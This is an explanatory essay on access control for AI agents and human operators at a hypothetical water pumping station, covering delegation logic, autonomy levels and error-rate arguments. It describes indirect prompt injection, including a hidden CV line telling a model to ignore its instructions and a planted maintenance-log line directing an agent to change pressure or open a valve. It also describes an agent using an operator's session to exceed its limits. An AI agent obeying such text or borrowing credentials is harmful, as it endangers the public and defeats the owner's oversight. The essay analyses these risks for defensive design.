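# Permissions that depend on who issued the command: AI agents and human operators in autonomous control systems

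## Control systems that take commands from both people and AI agents

A control system keeps a process in the state its owner wants, such as the water in a main at a chosen pressure or a room at a chosen temperature. A command here means a message that changes the system's state if the system accepts it, such as a new target pressure or an order to open a valve. For most of the history of control systems, commands came from either a person at a control panel or a fixed program that an engineer had written. Some systems now also accept commands from an AI agent, a program that uses a learned model to choose and send commands. When an agent and a human operator can both command the same equipment, the owner has to decide whether to give them the same permissions. Some owners give them different permissions, in which case the system may accept a command from the operator and refuse an identical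 one from the agent.

### The control loop and what sits around it

In a hypothetical pumping station that supplies a town's drinking water, a sensor measures the pressure in the outlet pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and works out whether the pumps should turn faster or slower. An actuator, a device that acts physically on the process, then makes the change. Here the actuator is the pump motor; in other systems it might be a valve or a circuit breaker. The new pump speed changes the pressure, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication on computers that control physical equipment, gives cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. People cannot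 reliably keep up with the faster loops, which is a large part of why automatic controllers exist.

When an operator enters a setpoint of 4.5 instead of 4.0, the controller keeps adjusting the machinery to meet that value for as long as it holds it. If the setpoint is wrong, even a controller in perfect working order will hold the mains at the wrong pressure until someone corrects it. Loops can also nest, with a value from one loop supplying the setpoint of another. One mistaken command then affects more of the system than the person who sent it may have expected.

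In a station like this, the controller would usually be a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that stores instructions for jobs like timing, counting and feedback control. Engineers often write those instructions in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a wiring diagram. For example, an instruction might run the pump if one contact is closed and another is open.

The supervisory software above the PLC, commonly called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many sites, displays them on an operator's screen and sends new setpoints down to the controllers. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre collects data from its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends setpoints as required. Operators give many of their commands at this level. It is also the easiest place to attach an AI agent,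 which can read the same values and write the same setpoints as the operator. Software at this level already issues some commands without a person, as in NIST's example of a rail system that stops a train before it enters a flooded section of track.

An interlock is a physical or programmed limit that applies to everyone who sends commands. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines it in its process-safety glossary as a protective response triggered by an out-of-limit process condition. The entry also covers devices that stop a machine from running while a hazard exists, and instruments that let one part of a process run only while another part is running, such as those that keep a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. Where the hazard is serious, plants often put these functions into a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. NIST notes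 that designers historically kept such systems physically separate from the ordinary controls so that the protection would still work if the controls failed, although some modern products let the two communicate.

A pressure interlock responds to pressure and has no input for who sent the last command, so it applies the same limit to an AI agent as to the chief engineer. This makes it a sound final safeguard, but it cannot give the two different permissions.

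### Who is asking, and what they may do

Permissions that differ by issuer (the person or AI agent to whom the system attributes a command) depend on two separate checks. Authentication establishes who issued the command, and authorisation determines whether that issuer may give it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a person "or other agent external to the protection system" who makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. The paper uses "principal" to mean the entity that holds authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability.

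The older definitions that use the word "agent" were not written with AI in mind, but they easily cover AI agents, as do current definitions. In its glossary, NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", and the entry for *authorization* covers the privileges of programs as well as users. Giving an AI agent its own identity and permissions therefore requires no new theory of access control.

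A door with a badge reader illustrates the two checks. The reader sends the badge's data to a controller, which verifies the credential, the token the holder uses to prove an identity. A server that stores each person's access privileges then approves or denies entry. The door to a pump hall can therefore stay locked to someone from accounts who has a genuine badge.

A rule for setpoint commands needs more detail than a rule for door commands. The system must check both the target and the value, and perhaps also how far the value has moved and how recently it last changed. An issuer's scope is the set of commands the issuer may give, including their targets, value ranges, rates and conditions.

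Permissions are usually set by the principle of least privilege, which gives every person and program only the permissions their job requires. NIST recommends restricting user privileges in industrial systems to what each role needs. This limits the damage from honest mistakes as well as attacks, and after an incident it shortens the list of issuers who could have caused it. But refusing a command at the wrong moment can be dangerous, more so for pumps than for office files. NIST therefore asks for strict access control that does not get in the way of people dealing with the equipment, especially in an emergency. This is a reason to give operators a wide range of permissions, and it applies to agents only to the extent that people rely on them in emergencies.

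### How an agent differs from older automation

Software has commanded pumps for decades, but an AI agent arrives at its commands differently. With ladder logic, an engineer chooses both the condition and the response beforehand, and a colleague can read and check the rule. Guidance on AI in industrial systems from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, written with agencies from five other countries, describes agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start autonomous actions using AI models. An agent works from a goal. If the goal is to hold the pressure steady using the least electricity, the agent may choose a setpoint, or a sequence of them, that no engineer had considered. Agents have already changed setpoints on a working air-handling plant (Joo and Kim, 2026, *Narrow and Deep*), and similar questions arise with agents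 in cloud network operations, where the equipment is digital.

An agent can also choose differently on the same input. Many agents run on a large language model, a model trained to continue text, and CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build randomness into the output of such models. Identical readings might yield a setpoint of 4.1 bar on Monday and 4.3 on Tuesday. Passing a test once therefore gives less assurance about an agent than about a conventional control program, which will pass again from the same starting state. The agent may fail the next time, so the tester has to run the case repeatedly to learn how often it passes.

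The agencies are also wary because language models sometimes fabricate plausible but false data. They conclude that such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial settings. They place language models mostly in the business layers of a company, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, and they advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. By that standard, giving an agent permission to write even a few setpoints is ambitious.

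Finally, an agent may follow a prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that it wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. The article calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and only writes something it will later process.

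In the pumping station, the equivalent might be a contractor's maintenance report with a hidden sentence giving a new pressure target. The agent reads the report to plan the day's work and sends the command. Authentication would not catch this, because the command does come from the agent, under its own valid credential.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, the attack David C's title compares it to. In SQL injection, someone types a database instruction into, say, a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, and a correctly built query guarantees that the engine will never interpret the form's contents as an instruction. A language model has no such division. It receives one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. Developers can train a model to prioritize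 genuine instructions, or mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that techniques like these make an attack harder. He is more skeptical of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword the attack without limit. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy instead, meaning a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the safeguards that matter are deterministic ones outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also recommends assuming that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can, and asking what the worst outcome would be. By that reasoning, any permission the owner grants the agent is also available to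 an attacker who hijacks it. This is one expert's judgement about current models, and better designs could make it outdated. But if an owner relies on the model to resist such attacks and it fails, anyone who can get the agent to read their text could control the pumps.

### The pumping station's limits

Suppose the invented station's pressure setpoint is 4.0 bar, enough to lift water about 40 metres. Operators may set it anywhere from 2.0 to 6.0 bar. The agent may set it from 3.5 to 4.5 bar, in steps of at most 0.2 bar, at least 10 minutes apart. An interlock stops the pumps at 6.5 bar, regardless of who issued the command.

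Under these rules the agent needs three commands to climb from 4.0 bar to its ceiling, for instance 4.2, then 4.4, then 4.5, and the third can come no sooner than 20 minutes after the first. An operator can go straight to 4.5 or 6.0 bar in one command. The agent's waiting time is meant to give a person some chance to look at the screen and object. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The agent's highest allowed setpoint is also 2.0 bar below the trip point, compared with 0.5 bar for an operator's.

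The interlock cannot replace these permissions because it acts on measured pressure. If a fault drives the pumps to full speed while the setpoint is a harmless 4.2 bar, the interlock will trip even though nobody has broken a rule. A hijacked agent's request for 6.0 bar would not trip it, because 6.0 is below the 6.5 bar trip point, so only the limit on the agent's own scope stops that command.

The limits can also combine to prevent the agent from correcting a setpoint. If an operator raises the setpoint to 5.5 bar and leaves, the agent cannot lower it, because every value it may choose is at least 1.0 bar away and its largest permitted step is 0.2 bar. It cannot act until a person lowers the setpoint to 4.7 bar or below. Whether this is a flaw or what the owner wanted depends on why the operator chose 5.5 bar.

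The example raises three questions. First, how does the station know who sent a command? It should accept a request for 5.0 bar from an operator and reject one from the agent, but the number is the same in both messages, and NIST observes that many industrial systems lack even password protection. Second, why should the limits differ, given that 5.0 bar puts the same strain on the pipes whoever requests it? Third, what happens when someone hijacks the agent, or when an uncompromised agent has a good reason to request 5.0 bar, such as firefighters opening hydrants at the far end of town?

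## What it means to issue a command

Before a pumping station's owner can limit the agent to 4.5 bar and let the operator go up to 6.0, the owner must decide who counts as the issuer of each command. This is easy when an operator types a number into a screen. It is harder when an agent drafts the number and an operator clicks "approve", or when the agent is using the operator's screen.

### The issuer and the others who handle a command

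The issuer of a command is the person or agent the system attributes it to when deciding whether to accept it. Other people and machines may also handle the command. Suppose an operator at home enters a pressure setpoint of 4.4 bar and a shift supervisor has to confirm it. The SCADA server then passes the setpoint to the PLC, which speeds up the pumps. The operator is the issuer. The supervisor is an approver, who can stop the command but did not originate it. The server is the sender, meaning the last machine to transmit the command, and the PLC executes it. If the PLC checked permissions by sender, it could not distinguish one issuer's commands from another's, because they all arrive from the same server.

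Commercial law makes a similar distinction. The *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996), a template for national statutes written by the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL), separates the originator of an electronic message from an intermediary who sends or stores it for someone else.

*AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on the authority of language-model agents, uses the older term "principal" for any person or language model whose contributions others can tell apart from everyone else's. Two agents that share a key don't meet this condition, so the station will treat them as a single issuer, whatever the owner intended.

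### Credential, decision and answerability

There are at least three ways to work out who issued a command. One is to look at the credential, meaning whose key, token or login the message carries. A computer can check this almost instantly.

Another approach is to ask who decided the command's target, value and timing. A rough test is whether a different choice by that person or agent would have produced a different command. For example, if the message would have contained 4.2 bar had the operator preferred it, the operator made the decision.

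The remaining criterion is who answers for the command afterwards to the owner, a regulator or a court. This is nearly always a person or a company, because an owner can switch an AI agent off but cannot discipline it or recover money from it.

When a person is at a keyboard, the three criteria usually identify the same individual, so Saltzer and Schroeder could treat the holder of an authorisation as the unit of accountability. With agents, the criteria can identify different parties. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025) attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties to the contract have agreed. Without such an agreement, it attributes the action to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected. Although the action remains the user's, the other party may not rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected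 it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

These rules govern contracts, not valve operations, so they are only an analogy. But it can be reasonable for a lawyer to attribute a command to a person and for an access-control system to attribute the same command to an agent. The lawyer needs a person who can be held responsible, while the station's permissions may depend on whether the command came from an agent.

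### Six commands at the pumping station

The invented station can receive commands in at least six ways, and the criteria agree on only one of them.

| Command | Whose credential | Whose decision | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed setpoint: an operator types 5.0 bar | Operator's | Operator's | Operator |
| Unread approval: an operator approves an agent's draft of 5.0 bar without reading it | Operator's | Agent's | Operator |
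| Borrowed session: an agent enters 5.0 bar in an operator's logged-in session | Operator's | Agent's | Operator, if they let the agent in |
| Stated goal: an operator states a goal and the agent derives the setpoints | Agent's | Shared | Operator, at least for the goal |
| Scheduled script: a scheduler runs a script the agent wrote yesterday | Scheduler's | Agent's, a day earlier | Whoever scheduled it |
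| Planted line: a line in a maintenance log tells the agent to open a valve | Agent's | The writer's, through the agent | Open to dispute |

In the unread approval, the operator approves a draft command without reading it. The draft is above the agent's own ceiling of 4.5 bar, and the approve button sends it from the operator's account. The operator had real power to refuse, but would have approved 4.8 or 5.4 bar just as readily, so the agent decided the value. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects people besides their user, treats whom an assistant represents and whether an approval is valid for that person as separate questions. An owner might well decide that an unread approval is not valid, but the station still has no simple way to distinguish it from a careful one.

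In the borrowed session, the agent works the mouse and keyboard while the operator is at lunch, and the log shows the operator's name. The 1996 model law addresses a related problem by letting the recipient treat a message as the originator's if it came from someone whose relationship with the originator gave them access to the originator's means of identification. That right ends once the recipient has had notice that the message is not the originator's and reasonable time to act on it, and it does not apply if reasonable care would have revealed the problem. The rule works tolerably well between trading companies, which can settle losses afterwards, but it is less useful at a pumping station, where assigning responsibility does not undo physical damage such as a burst main.

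When the operator states a goal, how much the agent decides depends on that goal. Suppose the setpoint is 4.0 bar and the operator asks for 4.4 by six o'clock, in two steps. The agent may change the setpoint by at most 0.2 bar per step, so both steps must be 0.2 bar and the agent chooses only their timing. If the operator instead asks it to spend less on electricity, the agent decides nearly everything.

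The scheduled script is an unusual case because the agent's part ends before the command is issued. An engineer can read a script of fixed instructions before it runs, as with older automation. If an engineer reads and adopts it, the decision becomes partly the engineer's. If nobody reads it, the choice the agent made the day before takes effect under the scheduler's credential. If the scheduler is allowed to set any pressure up to 6.0 bar, the agent in effect is too.

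The planted line is a prompt injection. The agent's credential is genuine, but whoever wrote the line chose which valve opened. The writer has no credential at the station and may never be found. The owner might then blame the operator who assigned the task, or the engineer who gave the agent access to the log, though neither wanted the valve open.

When a command arrives, the station can check its credential and any record of delegation that comes with it. It usually cannot observe who made the decision, and people may argue for months about who is responsible for it. In practice, the station therefore has to identify the issuer by the credential. Who decided and who is responsible still matter when judging whether the owner has assigned credentials sensibly. An owner who wants the agent's limits to apply to the agent's decisions has to make sure those decisions arrive under the agent's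 own credential, which does not happen in the cases of the borrowed session and the scheduled script.

### A notation for who is speaking for whom

Computer scientists worked out a notation for these problems in the early 1990s, when the machine acting for a person was typically a workstation. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, set out the logic. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, described a system they had built on it. Principals in this notation make statements. A principal can be a person, a program, a cryptographic key or a communication channel, and a statement can be a command. With O for the operator, G for the agent, K for a key and s for a command, the main expressions are:

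- O **says** s: O makes the statement s.
- O **controls** s: the system trusts O on s, so that if O says s, the system grants it. This is what it means for O to be on the access list for s.
- K ⇒ O, read "K **speaks for** O": if K says something, the system can conclude that O says it too.
- G|O, read "G **quoting** O": (G|O) says s means that G says that O says s.
- G **for** O: G acting on O's behalf, with evidence that O has delegated authority to G.

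"Says" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary English. Lampson and colleagues point out that only a channel can make a statement to a computer directly, since keystrokes, wires and ports always come between a person and a program. The system therefore infers "O says s", and O may never have seen s. They write that it means "we can proceed as though" O had uttered s.

Take the borrowed session, with s as "set the pressure to 5.0 bar" and Ch as the channel from the operator's logged-in session. The station reasons as follows:

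1. Ch ⇒ O, because the operator logged in.
2. Ch says s, because the message arrived on that channel.
3. O says s, from lines 1 and 2.
4. O controls s, because the operator is on the access list for 5.0 bar.
5. The station grants s, from lines 3 and 4.

The agent appears nowhere in this derivation, which would be the same if the operator had typed the number. The logic is valid, but the first line stopped being a safe assumption when the agent began using the session. A fuller version in the style of Lampson and colleagues would also name the workstation and the program running on it, but this would not distinguish the agent from the operator, because both use the same control program through the same mouse and keyboard. Lampson and colleagues allow a principal to hand its full authority to another, but they advise this only if the principal trusts the recipient as much as itself.

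For the stated goal, suppose the setpoint is now 4.2 bar and s is "set the pressure to 4.4 bar". The agent has its own key, K, and the operator has signed a certificate delegating to the agent. Abadi and colleagues write "G serves O" to mean that G is O's delegate.

1. K ⇒ G, because an authority that the station trusts has certified the agent's key.
2. K says O says s, because the agent signed the command and named the operator in it.
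3. (G|O) says s, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G serves O, because O has signed a certificate to that effect and the station trusts O on the matter.
5. (G for O) says s, from lines 3 and 4.

The station then looks for "G for O" on the access list for s. It finds the entry for 4.4 bar and grants the command. The list for 5.0 bar contains only O, so the station would refuse that command from the agent, even though the agent is O's delegate.

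Without the certificate, the reasoning stops at line 3, where the station has only the agent's claim to be passing on the operator's wishes. Abadi and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory in general. To express what the certificate adds, they imagine a delegation server, D, that backs up O's delegates. When G quotes O, D also quotes O, and "G for O" is defined as (G ∧ D)|O, where ∧ joins principals who make the same statement. Nobody has to build D, and Abadi and colleagues remark that it may even be better if D is imaginary, because then nobody can attack it.

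"G for O" is a compound identity that names both the agent and the person for whom it acts, and some access tokens now carry both names. The owner can then write permissions for the pair. For example, a file server can refuse to give a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even though the user has logged on there. The pair can also have more access than the user alone, as when the server lets a trusted machine acting for the user read files that the user may run but not read. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a paper on systems of several AI agents, is stricter. It treats a human user as the root of authority and allows each delegation only to narrow the authority it passes on. That seems the safer default for a water plant, though an owner might have good reason to let an agent make rapid small adjustments that operators may not make.

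G may also pass the job to a second agent, P, and the issuer then becomes P for (G for O). Under the simpler of the two checking methods that Abadi and colleagues describe, a chain matches an entry on the access list only if both have the same length and each name in the chain satisfies the corresponding name in the entry. An entry for "G for O" therefore does not admit P, and the owner has to decide about P separately.

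When the operator approves a command from the agent, both sign it, and the station concludes that (O ∧ G) says s. An owner can require this joint signature for commands that neither may give alone. But O ∧ G is at least as powerful as O, so if the operator alone may set 5.0 bar, the station will also accept that setting in a command that the agent drafted and the operator signed without reading.

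The scheduled script may run after the operator has gone home. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, a workstation loses its power to act for a user within about 30 minutes of logout. For longer jobs, they proposed a permanently available stand-in that would renew the credentials, but admitted they had not worked out the details.

The notation records credentials and delegations but not whose decision fixed a command's content, which the station's owner also cares about. With the planted line, the station can follow the same steps as for the stated goal and conclude that (G for O) says "open the valve", and the line's writer appears nowhere in those steps. Lampson and colleagues warn that a principal quoting another "could be mistaken or lying", and a hijacked agent is mistaken in this way. The notation also does not settle who answers for the command, since Abadi and colleagues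 conclude that the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention.

### Human-issued commands as a matter of degree

People also take part in an agent's decisions to different extents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), divides agents into five levels by the user's role. The user is the person or other agent that makes the initial request. From least to most agent autonomy, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An "operator" in this essay is a user who stays in charge throughout and calls on the agent for help, which is a narrower meaning than a human authorised to command the system.

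At the pumping station, a user in the operator role might ask the agent for a demand forecast and then choose a pressure of 4.4 bar. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time, so they might set the evening pressures and leave the overnight ones to the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. They might tell it that the hospital needs more pressure and let it choose the value. They may be unable to take the controls themselves.

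The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot proceed alone, for example because a setpoint needs a signature. The approver then accepts or rejects a finished proposal, such as a setpoint of 4.4 bar. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise affect what the agent does.

The user's part in choosing the setpoint shrinks from one role to the next. Yet in every role after the first, the agent could work in the user's session, and the log would show a human-issued command each time. A rule that lets humans set up to 6.0 bar therefore needs to specify the role at which a command stops counting as human-issued. A command that the agent proposes and the user approves counts as the agent's if the owner goes by who chose the value, but as the human's if the owner goes by who is answerable for it. Who chose the value seems the better test until there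 is a way to keep approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping", a problem the Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves open. NASA divides actions more coarsely into manual, mediated and automated, but the mediated category is still broad.

The unread approval is the weakest form of the approver role. With the stated goal, the user could be a consultant, an approver or an observer, depending on whether the agent asks questions. The borrowed session could involve almost any of the roles, and a reader of the log could not tell which. The planted line does not fit the scale because its writer is not the user.

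Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the tools an agent has. An agent limited to pressures between 3.5 and 4.5 bar could run all night unsupervised, while one that can operate every valve in the station might have to ask before each command. The owner can adjust the agent's scope and the user's role independently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to sort agents by risk and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

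The same role name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists the five roles, which describe the person, alongside a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that describes the AI's role. On the Morris scale, a "consultant" is an AI that takes a substantive part only when a person invokes it. On the Feng scale, the consultant is the person, and the agent takes the initiative. A supplier who describes a pump agent as "consultant level" could mean either.

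The same agent can also operate at several levels. *AuthorityLens* gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has one setting that asks the user for approval, another called "Approve for me" and a third that gives full access. The paper therefore measures authority for each configuration rather than for the whole agent. If the pumping station's agent had similar settings, its log would need to record which one was in force for each command, or nobody could later work out how much of the command was a person's choice.

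## The argument for tying permission to the issuer, and the objections

Since 5.0 bar strains the pipes equally whoever asks for it, the case for treating an operator's request and an agent's differently has to rest on how likely each is to be a mistake. It runs as follows:

1. Whether to accept a command depends on how likely it is to be wrong and on what a wrong one costs.
2. For the same command, that likelihood differs between operators and agents.
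3. The controller cannot tell whether a command is correct or what its issuer intended, but it can establish who the issuer is.
4. A rule that uses the issuer can therefore do better than a rule that ignores it.

A wrong command here means one that does harm given the station's state when the command arrives. The cause might be a misread gauge, a typing error or an attacker's instructions.

The argument starts with ordinary risk assessment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance on AI in industrial systems, adopts NIST's definition of risk, which combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety similarly, multiplying the probability that the agent breaks a constraint by the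 average severity of the breach and subtracting the result from one.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose that raising the invented station's pressure to 5.0 bar is worth £500 when it is the right thing to do, because people on upper floors get their water. When it is wrong an old main bursts, at a cost of £100,000. Refusing the command costs nothing. If p is the probability that the command is wrong, the average value of accepting it, in pounds, is:

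500 × (1 − p) − 100,000 × p

This equals zero when p = 500 / 100,500, or about 0.5%. The owner should accept the command only from issuers who get it wrong less often than that.

| Issuer | Error rate | Average value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.1% | +£399.50 | Accept |
| Agent | 1% | −£505 | Refuse |
| Same agent after improvement | 0.2% | +£299 | Accept |

A rule that ignores the issuer has to accept everyone's requests or refuse them all. If half the requests come from operators and half from the agent that is wrong 1% of the time, accepting them all loses about £53 per request, and refusing them all earns nothing. Accepting only the operators' requests earns about £200 per request received.

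Knowing the issuer helps only when it changes the decision. Once the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, both issuers are below the break-even rate, and a rule that accepts commands from either works just as well. An owner whose rule is "no agents above 4.5 bar" would then be rejecting commands worth £299 each. The argument therefore supports basing permission on measured error rates, and it supports excluding agents as such only while they make more errors than human operators.

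The break-even rate also depends on circumstances. If firefighters need the pressure and refusing a correct command would cost £20,000, the rate rises to about 17%, and even the unimproved agent passes easily. A fixed ceiling for the agent is therefore an approximation that works on ordinary evenings.

### Dangerous commands and interlocks

One objection is that if 5.0 bar can burst a main, perhaps nobody should be able to request it. An interlock that blocked the setting for everyone would need no credentials, and for some commands that is the right answer. If a wrong command cost £10 million and a right one were still worth £500, the break-even error rate would be 0.005%, and both issuers in the example are wrong far more often than that. A change from 4.0 to 4.2 bar that costs £2,000 when wrong has a break-even rate of 20%, so the station can accept it from either issuer.

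With error rates of 0.1% and 1%, the issuer matters only when a wrong command costs between roughly £50,000 and £500,000. Barring everyone from issuing those commands would be safe, but where a wrong command costs £100,000, it would lose about £400 per operator request. This range narrows as the two error rates get closer and disappears if they are equal.

Another problem with relying on interlocks alone is that they often protect equipment by stopping it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators in process plants handle faults that the predefined logic doesn't cover. They read alarms, procedures and trends, then try to move the plant to a safe mode without triggering a shutdown. Somebody has to be allowed to give unusual commands in that situation, and interlocks don't help decide who that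 should be.

### Human error, stolen credentials and better agents

Operators make mistakes too, and a thief with an operator's password can do damage on purpose. The operator who is wrong 0.1% of the time would fail the test if an intruder sent another 0.4% of the commands under the same login. Agents may also become more accurate. But the argument depends only on a difference in error rates, whichever is higher. If the agent proved more accurate than people at small overnight adjustments, the owner should let it make adjustments that operators aren't allowed to make.

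A harder problem is that the owner may not know either rate. Published trials of agents on industrial equipment are small. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a test of 50 tasks on an automated production system, in which 88% of the process sequences the agents generated ran successfully and achieved their objective. In Joo and Kim's live runs on an air-handling plant, agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. Neither figure can go straight into the formula, because missing a target is not the same as bursting a main. The 50-task result also comes from an earlier paper, and newer models may well do better.

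The samples are too small in any case. Even 14 successes in 14 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. An owner would need about 600 independent commands without a single error to show, at the same confidence, that an error rate is below 0.5%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass this test only about 30% of the time, so a fair test would have to be longer and allow for a few errors.

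For the £10 million command, the same kind of test would require about 60,000 error-free commands. This may explain why CISA recommends two kinds of rule. It tells owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance if the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety requirements, which is a rule about measured error. It also advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, which is a rule about the kind of issuer. The two are consistent if the second rule covers commands for which no feasible test could show that the agent is reliable enough. Operators haven't passed a 60,000-command test either. The case for letting them decide is that somebody must, and that a person can check a doubtful reading by other means, including sight and touch.

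Even a well-measured average success rate can mislead, because it doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their measures is consistency, which they calculate by taking the agent's success rate s on each task and averaging (2s − 1)² over all the tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same eight tasks in ten and always fails the other two, so it scores 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task and scores 0.36. The pumping station's owner could remove the tasks the first agent always fails from its scope and rely on it for the rest, but this wouldn't work for the second agent, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

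An agent's error rate also depends on its whole configuration, including the prompt as well as the model. Joo and Kim gave agents nine tasks replayed from their plant's records, with and without a detailed written description of the plant. With the description, agents avoided each task's most tempting misjudgment about 20 percentage points more often. An error rate that the owner measured with one prompt may therefore be very inaccurate for another. CISA also warns that models may lose accuracy when the production process changes, so a measured rate can become outdated even if the agent stays the same.

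Agents may be more likely than people to make the same mistakes as each other. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Suppose a second agent reviews the pumping agent's commands and stops nine out of ten wrong ones. The error rate then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which matches the operator's. But if the reviewer has the same blind spots, it may stop hardly any, and the rate stays near 1%. The paper draws on the views of more than 20 experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the security priorities they considered. It discloses that one author's company sells tools for overseeing agents.

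None of these measurements covers deliberate attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues exclude from their study. If an attacker controlled 3 in every 1,000 of the improved agent's commands, the agent's overall error rate would pass the break-even point. An owner who relies on a test result of 0.2% therefore also assumes that attackers will stay away or that some other control will keep them out.

### When the credential misleads

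The argument assumes that the controller can establish the issuer, but in the borrowed session the agent's 5.0 bar arrives under the operator's name.

The rule can still work if some of the commands under operators' logins come from the agent that is wrong 1% of the time, because a credential can be useful evidence about error without being conclusive. If the agent issues 10% of those commands, the error rate for the logins is 0.19%, still well below break-even. The agent's share would have to reach about 44% before the average command under an operator's login stopped being worth accepting.

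This reply is weaker than the averages suggest, because the mixing is unlikely to be random. An agent with access to both logins has the most reason to use the operator's login for commands that the station would refuse from the agent. Each such command still loses £505 on average. The better remedy is to keep the identities separate. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving agents short-lived identities with task-specific permissions, so that an agent does not inherit all of its user's permissions. CISA asks that the AI identity in the logs be distinct from ordinary user and machine identifiers.

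The same premise includes the claim that the controller cannot judge whether a command is correct, and that claim is too strong. In the framework that Vyas and colleagues propose, an external validator uses symbolic rules or a simulation to check every action the language model suggests before it is carried out. Joo and Kim's agents had to send each command through a layer of code that checked the target, the value, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and then the size and frequency of changes.

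Checks like these work well alongside a rule about issuers. If a validator stopped four in five of the agent's wrong commands and none of its right ones, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the agent would pass without any change to the model. But a validator catches only what its rules or simulation cover. If the simulation treated the old main as sound, the validator would let a command for 5.0 bar through. The issuer's record is still the best available guide to the errors the validator misses.

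### The confused deputy and the case for capabilities

Some computer scientists object to the conclusion itself, arguing that rules based on identity create a weakness of their own, the confused deputy. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file called STAT. The directory also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered BILL. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing records.

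The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Hardy considers having the compiler check for sensitive file names, but then someone would have to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

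Hardy's preferred answer is a capability, a token that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user without a capability for BILL cannot make the compiler write to it by typing the file's name.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) blame the problem on two features of access control lists, which record who may use each resource. First, a program names a resource separately from proving its right to use it, so the name can come from one party and the right from another. Second, the program does not select which of its permissions it is using, a condition called ambient authority. Such a program cannot reserve each permission for its intended purpose.

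The pumping station's rules have both features. Whoever wrote the planted line names a valve, and the agent's credential gives permission to open it. Making the rule depend on the issuer doesn't prevent this, because the station finds the agent on its list and opens the valve, just as Tymshare's operating system let the compiler write to the billing file.

It's less clear that capabilities would stop this attack. Miller and colleagues accept that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee that a deputy won't be confused, because the program still has to keep track of which token is for which purpose. An ordinary program can do this reliably, but if a language model holds a token for the valve, the planted line may lead it to use that token. David C's description of these models as "inherently confusable" applies to an agent holding capabilities as much as to one on an access list.

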